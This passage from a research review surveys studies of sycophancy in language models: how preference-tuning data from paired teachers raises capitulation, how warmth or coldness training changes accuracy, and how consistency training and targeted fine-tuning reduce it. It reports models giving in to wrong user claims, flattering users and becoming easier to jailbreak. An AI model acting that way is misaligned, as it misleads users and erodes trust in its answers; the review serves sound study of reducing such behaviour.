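Larger Qwen3 and Llama models generally gave in more often when the objection named no alternative, while the larger OLMo-2 model gave in less often. When the objection named a wrong answer, the largest model in every family gave in less often than the smallest. This second result fits the finding by De Marez and colleagues that larger assistants change their answers less easily. Qwen3-0.6B almost never changes its answer after a bare objection, but it accepts most of the wrong answers that users suggest, so it does not resist pressure in general. Perhaps small models often repeat their answer unless the user suggests another.

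Qwen3-32B gave in to bare objections about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. To find out whether this ratio matters, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on responses from other pairs of teachers, always from the same family. They predicted each student's capitulation from one number:

ln(rate of the chosen-response teacher ÷ rate of the rejected-response teacher)

They took the logarithm because of how DPO works. If one teacher writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(p_chosen/p_rejected), where p_chosen and p_rejected are the probabilities that the two teachers give a response. DPO then favours whatever the first teacher is more likely to write than the second, including in situations that never appear in the data. The logarithm alone explained 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). The GPT-judged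 data fitted the same line when the researchers averaged the rates of all the models that had written its chosen and rejected responses.

Part of that fit comes from pairs in which the weaker model wrote the chosen responses. Among the ten pairs in which the larger model wrote them, the published rates give an R² of about 0.58. There are also clear exceptions. For example, Qwen3-14B capitulates slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its responses over the 4B model's doubled the student's capitulation rate to 24.5%. The teachers' measured rates are a useful guide, but other differences between the teachers also matter.

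The larger of the two OLMo-2 models capitulates less, so comparing them helps separate the effect of a teacher's sycophancy from that of its strength. Training the student to prefer the 32B model's responses over the 7B model's left capitulation at about its SFT level, while the reverse preference raised it to 17.9%. A stronger teacher therefore does not always make the student capitulate more.

The student can also become much more sycophantic than either teacher. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time, but the model trained to prefer its responses did so 38.1% of the time, much as the Llama model used more bold headings than its examples did. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 to imitate all the chosen responses in its DPO data raised capitulation to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as the one from DPO.

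Six other methods that learn from the contrast between good and bad responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) all raised capitulation at least as much as DPO, to between 32% and 45%. The highest figure is doubtful because that model gave no readable letter in almost half of its second answers. Replacing DPO with a similar algorithm is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Geng and colleagues had suspected a similar side effect in safety tests. They trained Tülu-3 to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Tülu-3's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. With Tülu-3's original preference data, it was 79.1%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one.

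### Why the cause is hard to find in the data

OLMo 3's preference data doesn't favour responses that agree with mistaken users, although one might expect it to from the account by Shapira and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the pairs without knowing which response was the chosen one, and found agreement with the user in 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones.

The data favours accuracy over agreement. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. When only one endorsed a true belief, it was chosen 87.3% of the time. Blank and colleagues also found only 11 pairs, out of about 260,000, in which a user disputes a fact, and both responses in each did what the user asked.

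This is consistent with the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, which concerns the reward on the prompt where the model agrees, because training on one set of prompts can create a reward for giving in on another. A developer could therefore remove every visibly sycophantic response from the data and still train a sycophantic model.

Blank and colleagues tried to find the responsible pairs using the model's internal activity. They measured how this activity changed between SFT and DPO in the test conversations, then ranked the training pairs by how strongly they pushed it in the same direction. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce capitulation. In earlier research, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

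A second method was meant to find preference pairs that would push a model to act as if instructed to yield to social pressure. With OLMo 3's normal training settings, the top 25,000 pairs produced no more capitulation than 25,000 random ones. The method did find sycophancy-inducing pairs in an older preference dataset, so it can work on a different kind of data.

Capitulation rose with the amount of data, reaching 14.3% with 10,000 randomly sampled delta-learning pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. This suggests that many pairs each contribute a little. About 75,000 random delta-learning pairs were enough to match the full mixture's capitulation rate, which makes the failure of filtering less surprising. The filtering results suggest that the effect doesn't come from a small set of harmful examples, but they don't show that every pair contributes equally.

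### What each choice does to benchmark scores

Switching between GPT-judged and delta-learning pairs barely changed MMLU accuracy. OLMo 3 scored 57.2% with GPT-judged pairs and 57.7% with delta-learning pairs, and most of that gap comes from answers with no readable letter. Among readable answers, both models were right about 57.7% of the time. Across the ten pairs in which the larger teacher wrote the chosen responses, capitulation ranged from 11.9% to 38.1%, while MMLU accuracy stayed between 56.7% and 57.8%.

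Reversing the Qwen labels almost eliminated capitulation but cut MMLU accuracy to 39.3%. Some of this loss occurred because the student had learned from its weak teacher to write long answers, which the test's 16-token limit cut off. But even among readable answers, accuracy fell to about 50%. Although the weak teacher rarely backs down, a developer can't simply train a model to prefer its bad responses for that reason.

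MMLU is a poor test of what delta learning is meant to improve, especially when the model has only 16 tokens to answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family, compares the data sources on nine benchmarks. The table shows the average and four of the scores, including BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (precise instructions). The researchers started from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter SFT model and let it reason before answering, so its MMLU scores are higher than those in Blank and colleagues' test.

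| Preference data | Average of nine | MMLU | BigBench-Hard | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 67.6 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| First GPT-judged version | 55.4 | 67.6 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| Improved GPT-judged version | 57.4 | 68.5 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 | 68.7 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged | 60.4 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

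The first GPT-judged version did no better than the data from OLMo 2, which gave an average score of 55.5. The developers suspected that most models in the pool were so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They improved the data by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected response. GPT-judged data therefore also requires a gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, but these can come from many models.

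Training on the improved GPT-judged data gives an average capability score of 57.4, and training on the delta-learning data gives 57.6. Blank and colleagues report capitulation rates of 21.1% and 38.1%, respectively. Judge-selected data therefore seems to reduce capitulation at about the same average capability, although models trained on it are worse at mathematics and better at following precise instructions.

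However, dropping the delta-learning pairs from OLMo 3's mixture and keeping only the judge-selected data would lower the benchmark average by 3.0 points, while lowering capitulation from 31.6% to 21.1%. About half of the benchmark loss comes from BigBench-Hard, and mathematics accounts for much of the rest. Later reinforcement learning might recover some of it.

This comparison combines results from two studies. Blank and colleagues report only capitulation and MMLU scores, and the comparison in *Olmo 3* includes no sycophancy test. The two groups also trained different checkpoints. The evidence suggests a trade-off in this recipe but is too indirect to give its exact size.

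For Tülu-3, the cost appears smaller. Geng and colleagues found that the model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before preference tuning, 63.0 after tuning on the original GPT-judged data, and 63.4 after tuning on their best delta-learning data. When GPT-4o relabelled the delta-learning pairs, the average was 62.9. However, Geng and colleagues used small Qwen2.5 models as teachers, while Blank and colleagues measured capitulation with Qwen3 teachers. With the Qwen3 teachers, replacing the original data with delta-learning data raised MMLU accuracy from 57.5% to 58.5% and capitulation from 7.0% to 27.0%.

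Using less delta-learning data also involves a trade-off between sycophancy and capability. With 20,000 pairs, capitulation was only 17.9%, but in the OLMo 3 developers' tests, scores for chat quality and logic puzzles kept improving up to about 75,000–100,000 pairs. Skipping preference tuning altogether would sacrifice more capability. In the released 7-billion-parameter assistant, DPO raised the MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6 and the BigBench-Hard score from 51.0 to 69.3.

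### Choosing better teachers

Some researchers doubt that delta learning matches judged data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on the same prompts with different responses. Judged responses from many models raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while responses from single pairs of teachers lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Judged data also gave better results in all six other models they tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

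They attribute this to habits that give away which teacher wrote a response. Suppose that a trait such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of one teacher's responses and p_r of the other's. If those two teachers write every pair, a classifier that looks only at this trait can identify the chosen response with accuracy:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If one teacher uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time. More data from the same teachers doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. With a larger pool of teachers, a model may write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, so its habits partly cancel out. For one pair of teachers, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen and rejected answers to mathematics problems.

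Curci and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but the same reasoning may explain why GPT-judged data transfers less of it. But a pool of models doesn't remove a trait that the stronger ones generally share, because they still write more of the chosen responses. Blank and colleagues give a similar explanation for why GPT-judged data raised OLMo 3's capitulation at all.

Differences in training set-up may partly explain the disagreement over benchmark scores. Geng and colleagues found that delta learning slightly outperformed judged data on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, 55.0 to 54.8. Both Geng and colleagues and the OLMo 3 developers adjusted the amount of data to get the best results, while Curci and colleagues trained every model for 1,000 steps. Too much preference tuning can lower scores, so using a fixed number of steps might have put delta learning at a disadvantage.

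Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy. A developer could also look for a stronger teacher that capitulates less than the weaker one, as in their OLMo-2 pair. Training on that pair gave about the same MMLU score as training on the original Qwen pair (57.6% against 57.7%), with less than a third as much capitulation.

It is less certain to match the Qwen pair on mathematics or instruction following. The closest evidence comes from Curci and colleagues, who paired OLMo-2-32B with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model instead of the 7B one. Responses from that pair gave a larger average gain than those from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B in four of the five models trained on both. All the gains were small, at most 1.3 points. The judged data did better in four of those five models and nearly tied in the other.

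## Training models to be warmer or colder

A developer could train a model to write more directly and with less flattery, instead of changing the preference data. Whether that would lower performance depends on how much a model's tone affects its answers. In the largest experiment on this, most of the models were trained to sound warmer, and they became less accurate. The few trained to sound colder did about as well as before, or better.

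### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models already trained as assistants: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and the closed model GPT-4o. They took 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend, with empathy, reassurance and informal wording, while keeping the facts unchanged. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models sounded warmer.

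The researchers tested the models on 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the models' free-text answers. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945, the warm Mistral-Small replied that many believe he escaped to Argentina.

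The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warmth training raised errors by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The abstract reports larger increases of 10 to 30 points, which describe the worst cases better than the typical one.

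The study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a wrong answer | Sad and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
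| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The researchers also tried prompts that expressed anger, happiness, closeness to the model, or high or low stakes. Errors rose by at least 10 points in about a third of the combinations of model and prompt, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen.

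Sadness had the largest effect of any context. Pooled across all five models, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The gap widened greatly for Qwen and both Llama models, but for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o it was smaller than on plain questions.

### Training for coldness

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be concise, direct and emotionally neutral. Depending on the test, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The cold GPT-4o's results were close to the original's. The preprint gives error rates for Qwen and Llama.

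| Model and prompt | Original (%) | Cold (%) | Warm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, plain question | 21.8 | 14.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, user states a wrong answer | 28.3 | 22.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, user is sad | 21.5 | 17.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, plain question | 17.4 | 18.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, user states a wrong answer | 21.2 | 21.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, user is sad | 18.5 | 19.1 | 39.3 |

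Across all the prompts, cold training lowered Llama's error rate by 4 to 8 points and changed Qwen's by no more than 1.3. Making the models more direct therefore did little or no harm to their accuracy on these tasks.

It is less clear that directness caused Llama's improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. GPT-4o made the cold replies by stripping down the warm ones, so Llama may have improved partly by imitating text that a stronger model had edited.

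### What the standard tests missed

The warm models' scores on common benchmarks hardly changed. Mistral-Small scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after warmth training, even though its error rate on plain open-ended questions had risen by 15 points. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, no model's score changed by more than 2.7 points. The main exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU, while GPT-4o lost 2.1 points on the same test, a small drop but larger than the margin of error.

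A general weakening of safeguards probably didn't cause the errors, because warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench, a safety benchmark. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

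A benchmark that misses a loss of accuracy can also miss a gain. If a developer made a model more direct and its open-ended answers improved as much as Llama's did, its MMLU score might not change, and the developer might conclude that tone made no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues report MMLU and GSM8K scores only for the original and warm models, so their results don't show whether these benchmarks missed gains in the cold models. They also leave open why the two kinds of test give different results, though one possible reason is that multiple-choice questions leave little room for reassurance or vagueness.

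### Fine-tuning without a change of tone

Ibrahim and colleagues did not train any model on the original replies with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. Training on the unchanged replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Averaged over the three models and over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with unchanged replies and 5.9 points with warm ones.

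In small models, much of the apparent capability loss from warmth may come from fine-tuning on old chat logs. That doesn't explain why the cold models in the *Nature* study avoided the loss, since they were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones. But the cold models whose size is known had at least 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o had rewritten all the replies used to train the cold models. Shi and colleagues used smaller models, about ten times as many conversations, and unedited replies from older versions of ChatGPT. Neither study compares warm, cold and unchanged replies on the same model.

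Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other, which they call adaptive, used a direct tone for mathematics and logic, a firm one for prompts that invite sycophancy, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support. Even the warm version of this better-matched data had little effect on factual knowledge. Llama's scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA did not change.

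The results were different for honesty under pressure, which MASK tests by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. The warm version lowered scores by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in the DeepSeek model. The adaptive version lowered them by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, but raised Qwen3's by 20. This suggests that warmth can affect a model's honesty more than its knowledge. However, the test has only 125 questions, and the firm replies in the adaptive data probably taught the models to correct users as well as to sound firm.

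The adaptive version's only sizeable capability loss was in Llama, whose score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 43% to 32%. The other two models' scores changed by 3 points or less, so the drop may be specific to Llama.

Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to test questions and found that their warm models were not unusually sensitive to them. On medical reasoning, the warm and adaptive versions of Llama each lost 4 points. The original Llama lost 14, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Shi and colleagues' finding differs from the *Nature* result for sadness, but their finding averages over four emotions and covers only small models.

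### Other trained personalities

Training models to adopt a wider range of personalities also had little effect on standard benchmark scores. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into each of three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One persona flattered users and always agreed, another was gentle and loving, and a third was candid and told hard truths. For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A teacher model followed these statements to write the chosen responses for DPO, and the rejected responses were the ordinary ones from the model being trained. The researchers then trained that model on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations in character.

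Maiya and colleagues report that training models to adopt personas had little or no effect on common benchmarks. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a more candid model. But one of the personas was sycophantic, so stable scores on those benchmarks don't show that a personality is harmless.

An older study, *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), trained models on dialogues that expressed high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits. Models trained for high agreeableness did better on reasoning tests than those trained for low agreeableness, which is evidence against a simple rule that less pleasant models reason better. But agreeableness here covers friendliness and cooperation in general. The study also modelled its dialogues on Facebook posts by people with high or low scores, and posts by less agreeable people may differ in more than directness.

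In a single reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues rewarded empathetic replies, with smaller reward terms for length and general quality. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5 and its mathematics score stayed at 87%, but its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. The study had no comparison run with a different reward, so the losses may not come from empathy itself.

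### Tone and agreement inside a model

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested in 2025 whether models represent tone and agreement separately. If the two were one trait, making a model blunter would also make it give in less. The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, and varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply included praise. They could then compare three behaviours: sycophantic agreement with a wrong claim, genuine agreement with a correct one, and praise such as "You are fantastic".

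Like Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the researchers calculated a direction for each behaviour at each layer, one of the successive steps in which a model processes text. A direction is the average difference in internal activity between cases with and without the behaviour. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In Qwen3-30B, the similarity between sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers and had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general first and to separate genuine from sycophantic agreement later. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout.

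Two behaviours can have different directions and still depend on each other, so the researchers also steered the model by adding or subtracting each direction as it answered. In Qwen3-30B, steering sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 points on average across layers and the rates of other behaviours by at most 1.0. Steering praise changed its rate by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4 on average. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the others by up to 7.9.

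The effects also held when the researchers first removed the directions of the other two behaviours. On harder questions about common misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement still changed it at least 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. Although the behaviours have separate directions, persona vectors, which represent sycophancy as a single character trait, can shift several forms of it at once.

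These results show that a model can praise a user without accepting a false claim, and vice versa. They are weaker evidence about reducing sycophancy. The models rarely agreed with wrong claims in the main tests, so the researchers mostly made them more sycophantic. Explicit praise is also narrower than warmth, which includes sympathy, informality and reassurance.

### Why warmth can still increase agreement

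Even if a model can separate warmth from agreement, training it to change one may change both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others. A model trained on human text may learn to associate the two, so training it to write warmly could also make it agree more.

Their data support this, but the effect is smaller than the headline result suggests. When users stated a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11.0 points higher than the originals'. But it was also 7.6 points higher when users stated no answer, so only 3.4 points reflect greater deference to the user, and the rest reflects a general loss of accuracy.

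The next table uses the preprint's results to separate deference from accuracy for each model. It shows how many points of accuracy a model lost when the user added a wrong answer to a plain question. "Warm prompt" means that, instead of training the model to be warm, the researchers told it to be warm in a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model | Original | Warm training | Warm prompt | Cold training |
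|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 9.0 | – | – |
| Mistral-Small | 7.4 | 5.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.8 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.7 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 5.1 | – | – |

Warmth training clearly increased deference in only three of the five models, and differences of a point or two may be chance. In the larger Llama, accuracy and deference did not change together. Cold training made it more accurate but no less influenced by a user who was wrong. The warm prompt raised its accuracy on plain questions from 78.1% to 82.5% but also made it more likely to agree with a user's error. The same prompt made Qwen worse on both measures.

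Shi and colleagues give a clearer example of a blunt model that agrees with its user. They tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using questions on which the user had already stated an opinion. The plainest prompt was to give concise, accurate answers without emotional language. Both models agreed with the user most often under this prompt, at rates of 93% and 96%. These rates were a few points lower with prompts for more warmth.

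The prompt that reduced agreement most allowed warmth but put accuracy first and told the model to correct wrong beliefs clearly. Telling a model when to disagree worked better than telling it to sound neutral, but even with this prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89% of the time and Llama 77%. Compared with the plainest prompt, it raised TruthfulQA scores by 3 points in GPT-4o-mini and 6 in Llama. GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell by 3 points, while Llama's rose by 6.

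## Benchmark scores after sycophancy is trained down

Several research teams have made a model less sycophantic and then retested its general ability. These experiments are the most direct test for a capability cost because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. On multiple-choice tests, the better methods usually changed scores by no more than two or three points, and some of those changes were gains. The few studies that also tested mathematics, programming or instruction following found some losses, though not with every method.

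### Synthetic examples

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports the earliest of these experiments. Wei and colleagues wanted to teach a model that a user's opinion doesn't affect whether a claim is true. They turned labelled text from 17 public datasets, such as a film review labelled positive, into true or false claims about the labels. They added a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and set the correct answer by the label alone.

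The researchers also removed every claim that the model misjudged when no opinion was attached. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn from it that truth doesn't depend on opinion, and may learn to guess instead. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained the model for 1,000 steps.

They did this with four Flan-PaLM models of 8 to 540 billion parameters. Afterwards, the models sided with the user on opinion questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user endorsed them. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse on this test and agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it had never reliably distinguished true claims from false ones.

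Wei and colleagues also gave the same models 1,000 more steps of ordinary instruction tuning, so this is one of the few studies with a proper control. The table shows the range of changes across the models. BIG-Bench Hard is the set of reasoning problems that the OLMo 3 developers also used.

| Test | After anti-sycophancy training (%) | After more instruction tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard | −1.6 to +0.6 | −3.6 to +0.7 |
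| Same tests, with written reasoning | −1.5 to +3.1 | As low as −4.7 |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | −1.2 to +0.1 | As low as −1.6 |

The largest MMLU loss, 1.6%, was in one of the 62-billion-parameter models. That model lost 3.6% after ordinary instruction tuning, so the anti-sycophancy data probably didn't cause the 1.6% loss.

The small loss in capability may partly reflect how narrow the change was. Papadatos and Freedman note that most of the improvement came on one of the three opinion tests, the one about language research, and did not carry over to politics or philosophy. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), O'Brien, Seto and colleagues repeated the method on Gemma-2-2B. Agreement with the user fell from 91% to 49% on the language-research questions, where 50% means no tendency to side with the user, but only from 90% to 80% on philosophy. The model also became slightly more willing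 to accept a user's delusions.

### Consistency training

If a model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, those answers can be used to train it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on four open-weight Gemma models and the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier, works on the model's written answers:

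1. Ask the model a plain question and save its answer.
2. Add a misleading cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the question with the cue.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity instead. The researchers record the original model's activity as it reads the plain question, then train the model to reproduce that activity when it reads the question with the cue. The quantity they minimise is:

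ACT loss = average of ‖activity with the cue − original activity without it‖²

The average covers every layer and every token in the ending that both prompts share. Matching activations at all positions made training unstable. ACT doesn't train the model on answers, so the model can't learn new facts or a new writing style from it.

A preliminary test suggested that this could work. Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time when it read the question with the cue. This rose to 86% when the researchers copied in the model's activity from reading the plain question, and to 65% when they copied the activity at only one layer.

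Irpan and colleagues trained the models on questions from three multiple-choice and reasoning sets, then tested them on a separate set, MMLU, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each original model avoided the wrong suggestion, its ordinary MMLU accuracy, and the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

| Model | Avoided wrong suggestion (%) | BCT | ACT | MMLU (%) | BCT | ACT |
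|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | +12.8 | +15.1 | 61.0 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | +9.6 | +12.0 | 76.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | +11.9 | +11.2 | 65.9 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | +11.7 | +12.3 | 81.4 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | +3.2 | +0.7 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −2.5 |

BCT made all four Gemma models much less sycophantic without lowering their MMLU scores. Irpan and colleagues describe the MMLU gains on the two 27-billion-parameter models as about two standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They conclude that BCT doesn't harm MMLU performance, but Gemini's score fell by 1.2 points. Relative to its margin of error, that loss is at least as large as the gain on Gemma 3 27B, so it is hard to treat the gain as real and dismiss the loss.

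ACT more clearly lowered MMLU scores in two models. It cut Gemma 2 2B's score by 2.4 points while greatly reducing sycophancy, and Gemini's by 2.5 points while barely reducing it. Gemini already avoided most wrong suggestions, so neither method had much to improve. The researchers also turned off Gemini's visible reasoning, which leaves open how either method would affect a model that reasons before answering.

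The MMLU gains may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which made up most of the training questions, and don't necessarily show that resisting users makes a model more knowledgeable. The researchers suggest this as one explanation for the gains after ACT. They also suggest that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text may attend better to the rest. A control trained on the same questions without the cues would help to separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

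Using MMLU to measure both sycophancy and accuracy also makes the two scores partly dependent on each other. The sycophancy test counts an answer as sycophantic even when the model would have chosen the suggested option anyway, so a better-informed model seems slightly less sycophantic. This can't explain most of the improvement, since avoidance rose by around 10 points or more in the Gemma models while accuracy rose by less than 2. But using MMLU for both measures means that all the evidence comes from one kind of question.

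Consistency training also relies on the model behaving well without the cue. If it doesn't, the method can make bad behaviour more consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani found that consistency training reduced some faults in models deliberately trained to misbehave but strengthened others, especially sycophancy. They recommend reducing sycophancy by other means first. Irpan and colleagues limited this risk by filtering out prompts on which the original model already behaved badly.

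### Answers from an older model

To test the effect of reusing training data written by an earlier model, as developers often do, Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on non-sycophantic answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another comparison, they used DPO, with the model's answer to the plain question as the chosen response and its answer to the question with the cue as the rejected one. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points.

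| Model | Avoided suggestion, GPT-3.5 answers | MMLU, GPT-3.5 answers | Avoided suggestion, DPO | MMLU, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +12.9 | −8.2 | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.9 | −0.6 | +4.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | −1.7 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.6 | −23.9 | −13.0 | −0.7 |

All five models scored lower on MMLU after training on GPT-3.5's answers than after BCT. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally in Gemma 2 2B, but its MMLU score fell 8.2 points after training on GPT-3.5's answers and did not fall after BCT. Since both methods aimed to teach the same behaviour, the loss must come from the answers. Training on GPT-3.5's answers also lowered Gemini's score by 23.9 points and made it more sycophantic.

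Benchmark scores seem to fall less when the model that wrote the training answers is closer to the model being trained. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, the researchers used answers from the model generation just before the one they were training, and MMLU scores were only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh answers. Shi and colleagues' models lost accuracy after training on unedited old ChatGPT replies, which is consistent with this. A developer who sees a capability loss after anti-sycophancy training should therefore check where the training answers came from before attributing the loss to lower sycophancy.

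DPO hardly changed MMLU scores. It reduced sycophancy more than any other method on the smallest model, but it made Gemini much more sycophantic.

### Changing only part of a model

Some researchers have tried to limit side effects by training only the parts of a model that contribute most to sycophancy. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses capitulation in Llama-2 and Mistral models. After an objection without evidence, Llama-2-13B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 81% of questions.

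The researchers first looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that move information between parts of the text. They ran the model on a conversation in which the user doubted its answer, but replaced one head's output with what that head produced when the user agreed. They counted the head as responsible if this made the model less likely to apologise. Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling these step by step cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

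They then fine-tuned two versions of each model to keep correct answers, one by training only these heads and the other by ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced sycophancy but made the models worse at arithmetic and programming. Training only the heads reduced sycophancy at least as much, with little loss of either ability.

Targeted training may have few side effects partly because it changes so little, leaving even other kinds of sycophancy mostly intact. When O'Brien and colleagues tried it on Gemma-2-2B, agreement with the user's opinions on language research fell only from 91% to 90%, and agreement on philosophy did not fall at all. Their own method trains about 3% of the model's neurons, chosen using internal features that predict sycophantic replies. It reduced agreement on both sets of questions to about 50%, but raised agreement on political questions from 50% to 80%,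 an increase that the first two tests alone would have missed.

An even smaller change can work without any further training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5-7B, out of billions in each. To choose them, they estimated how much removing each weight would reduce the probability of a sycophantic response:

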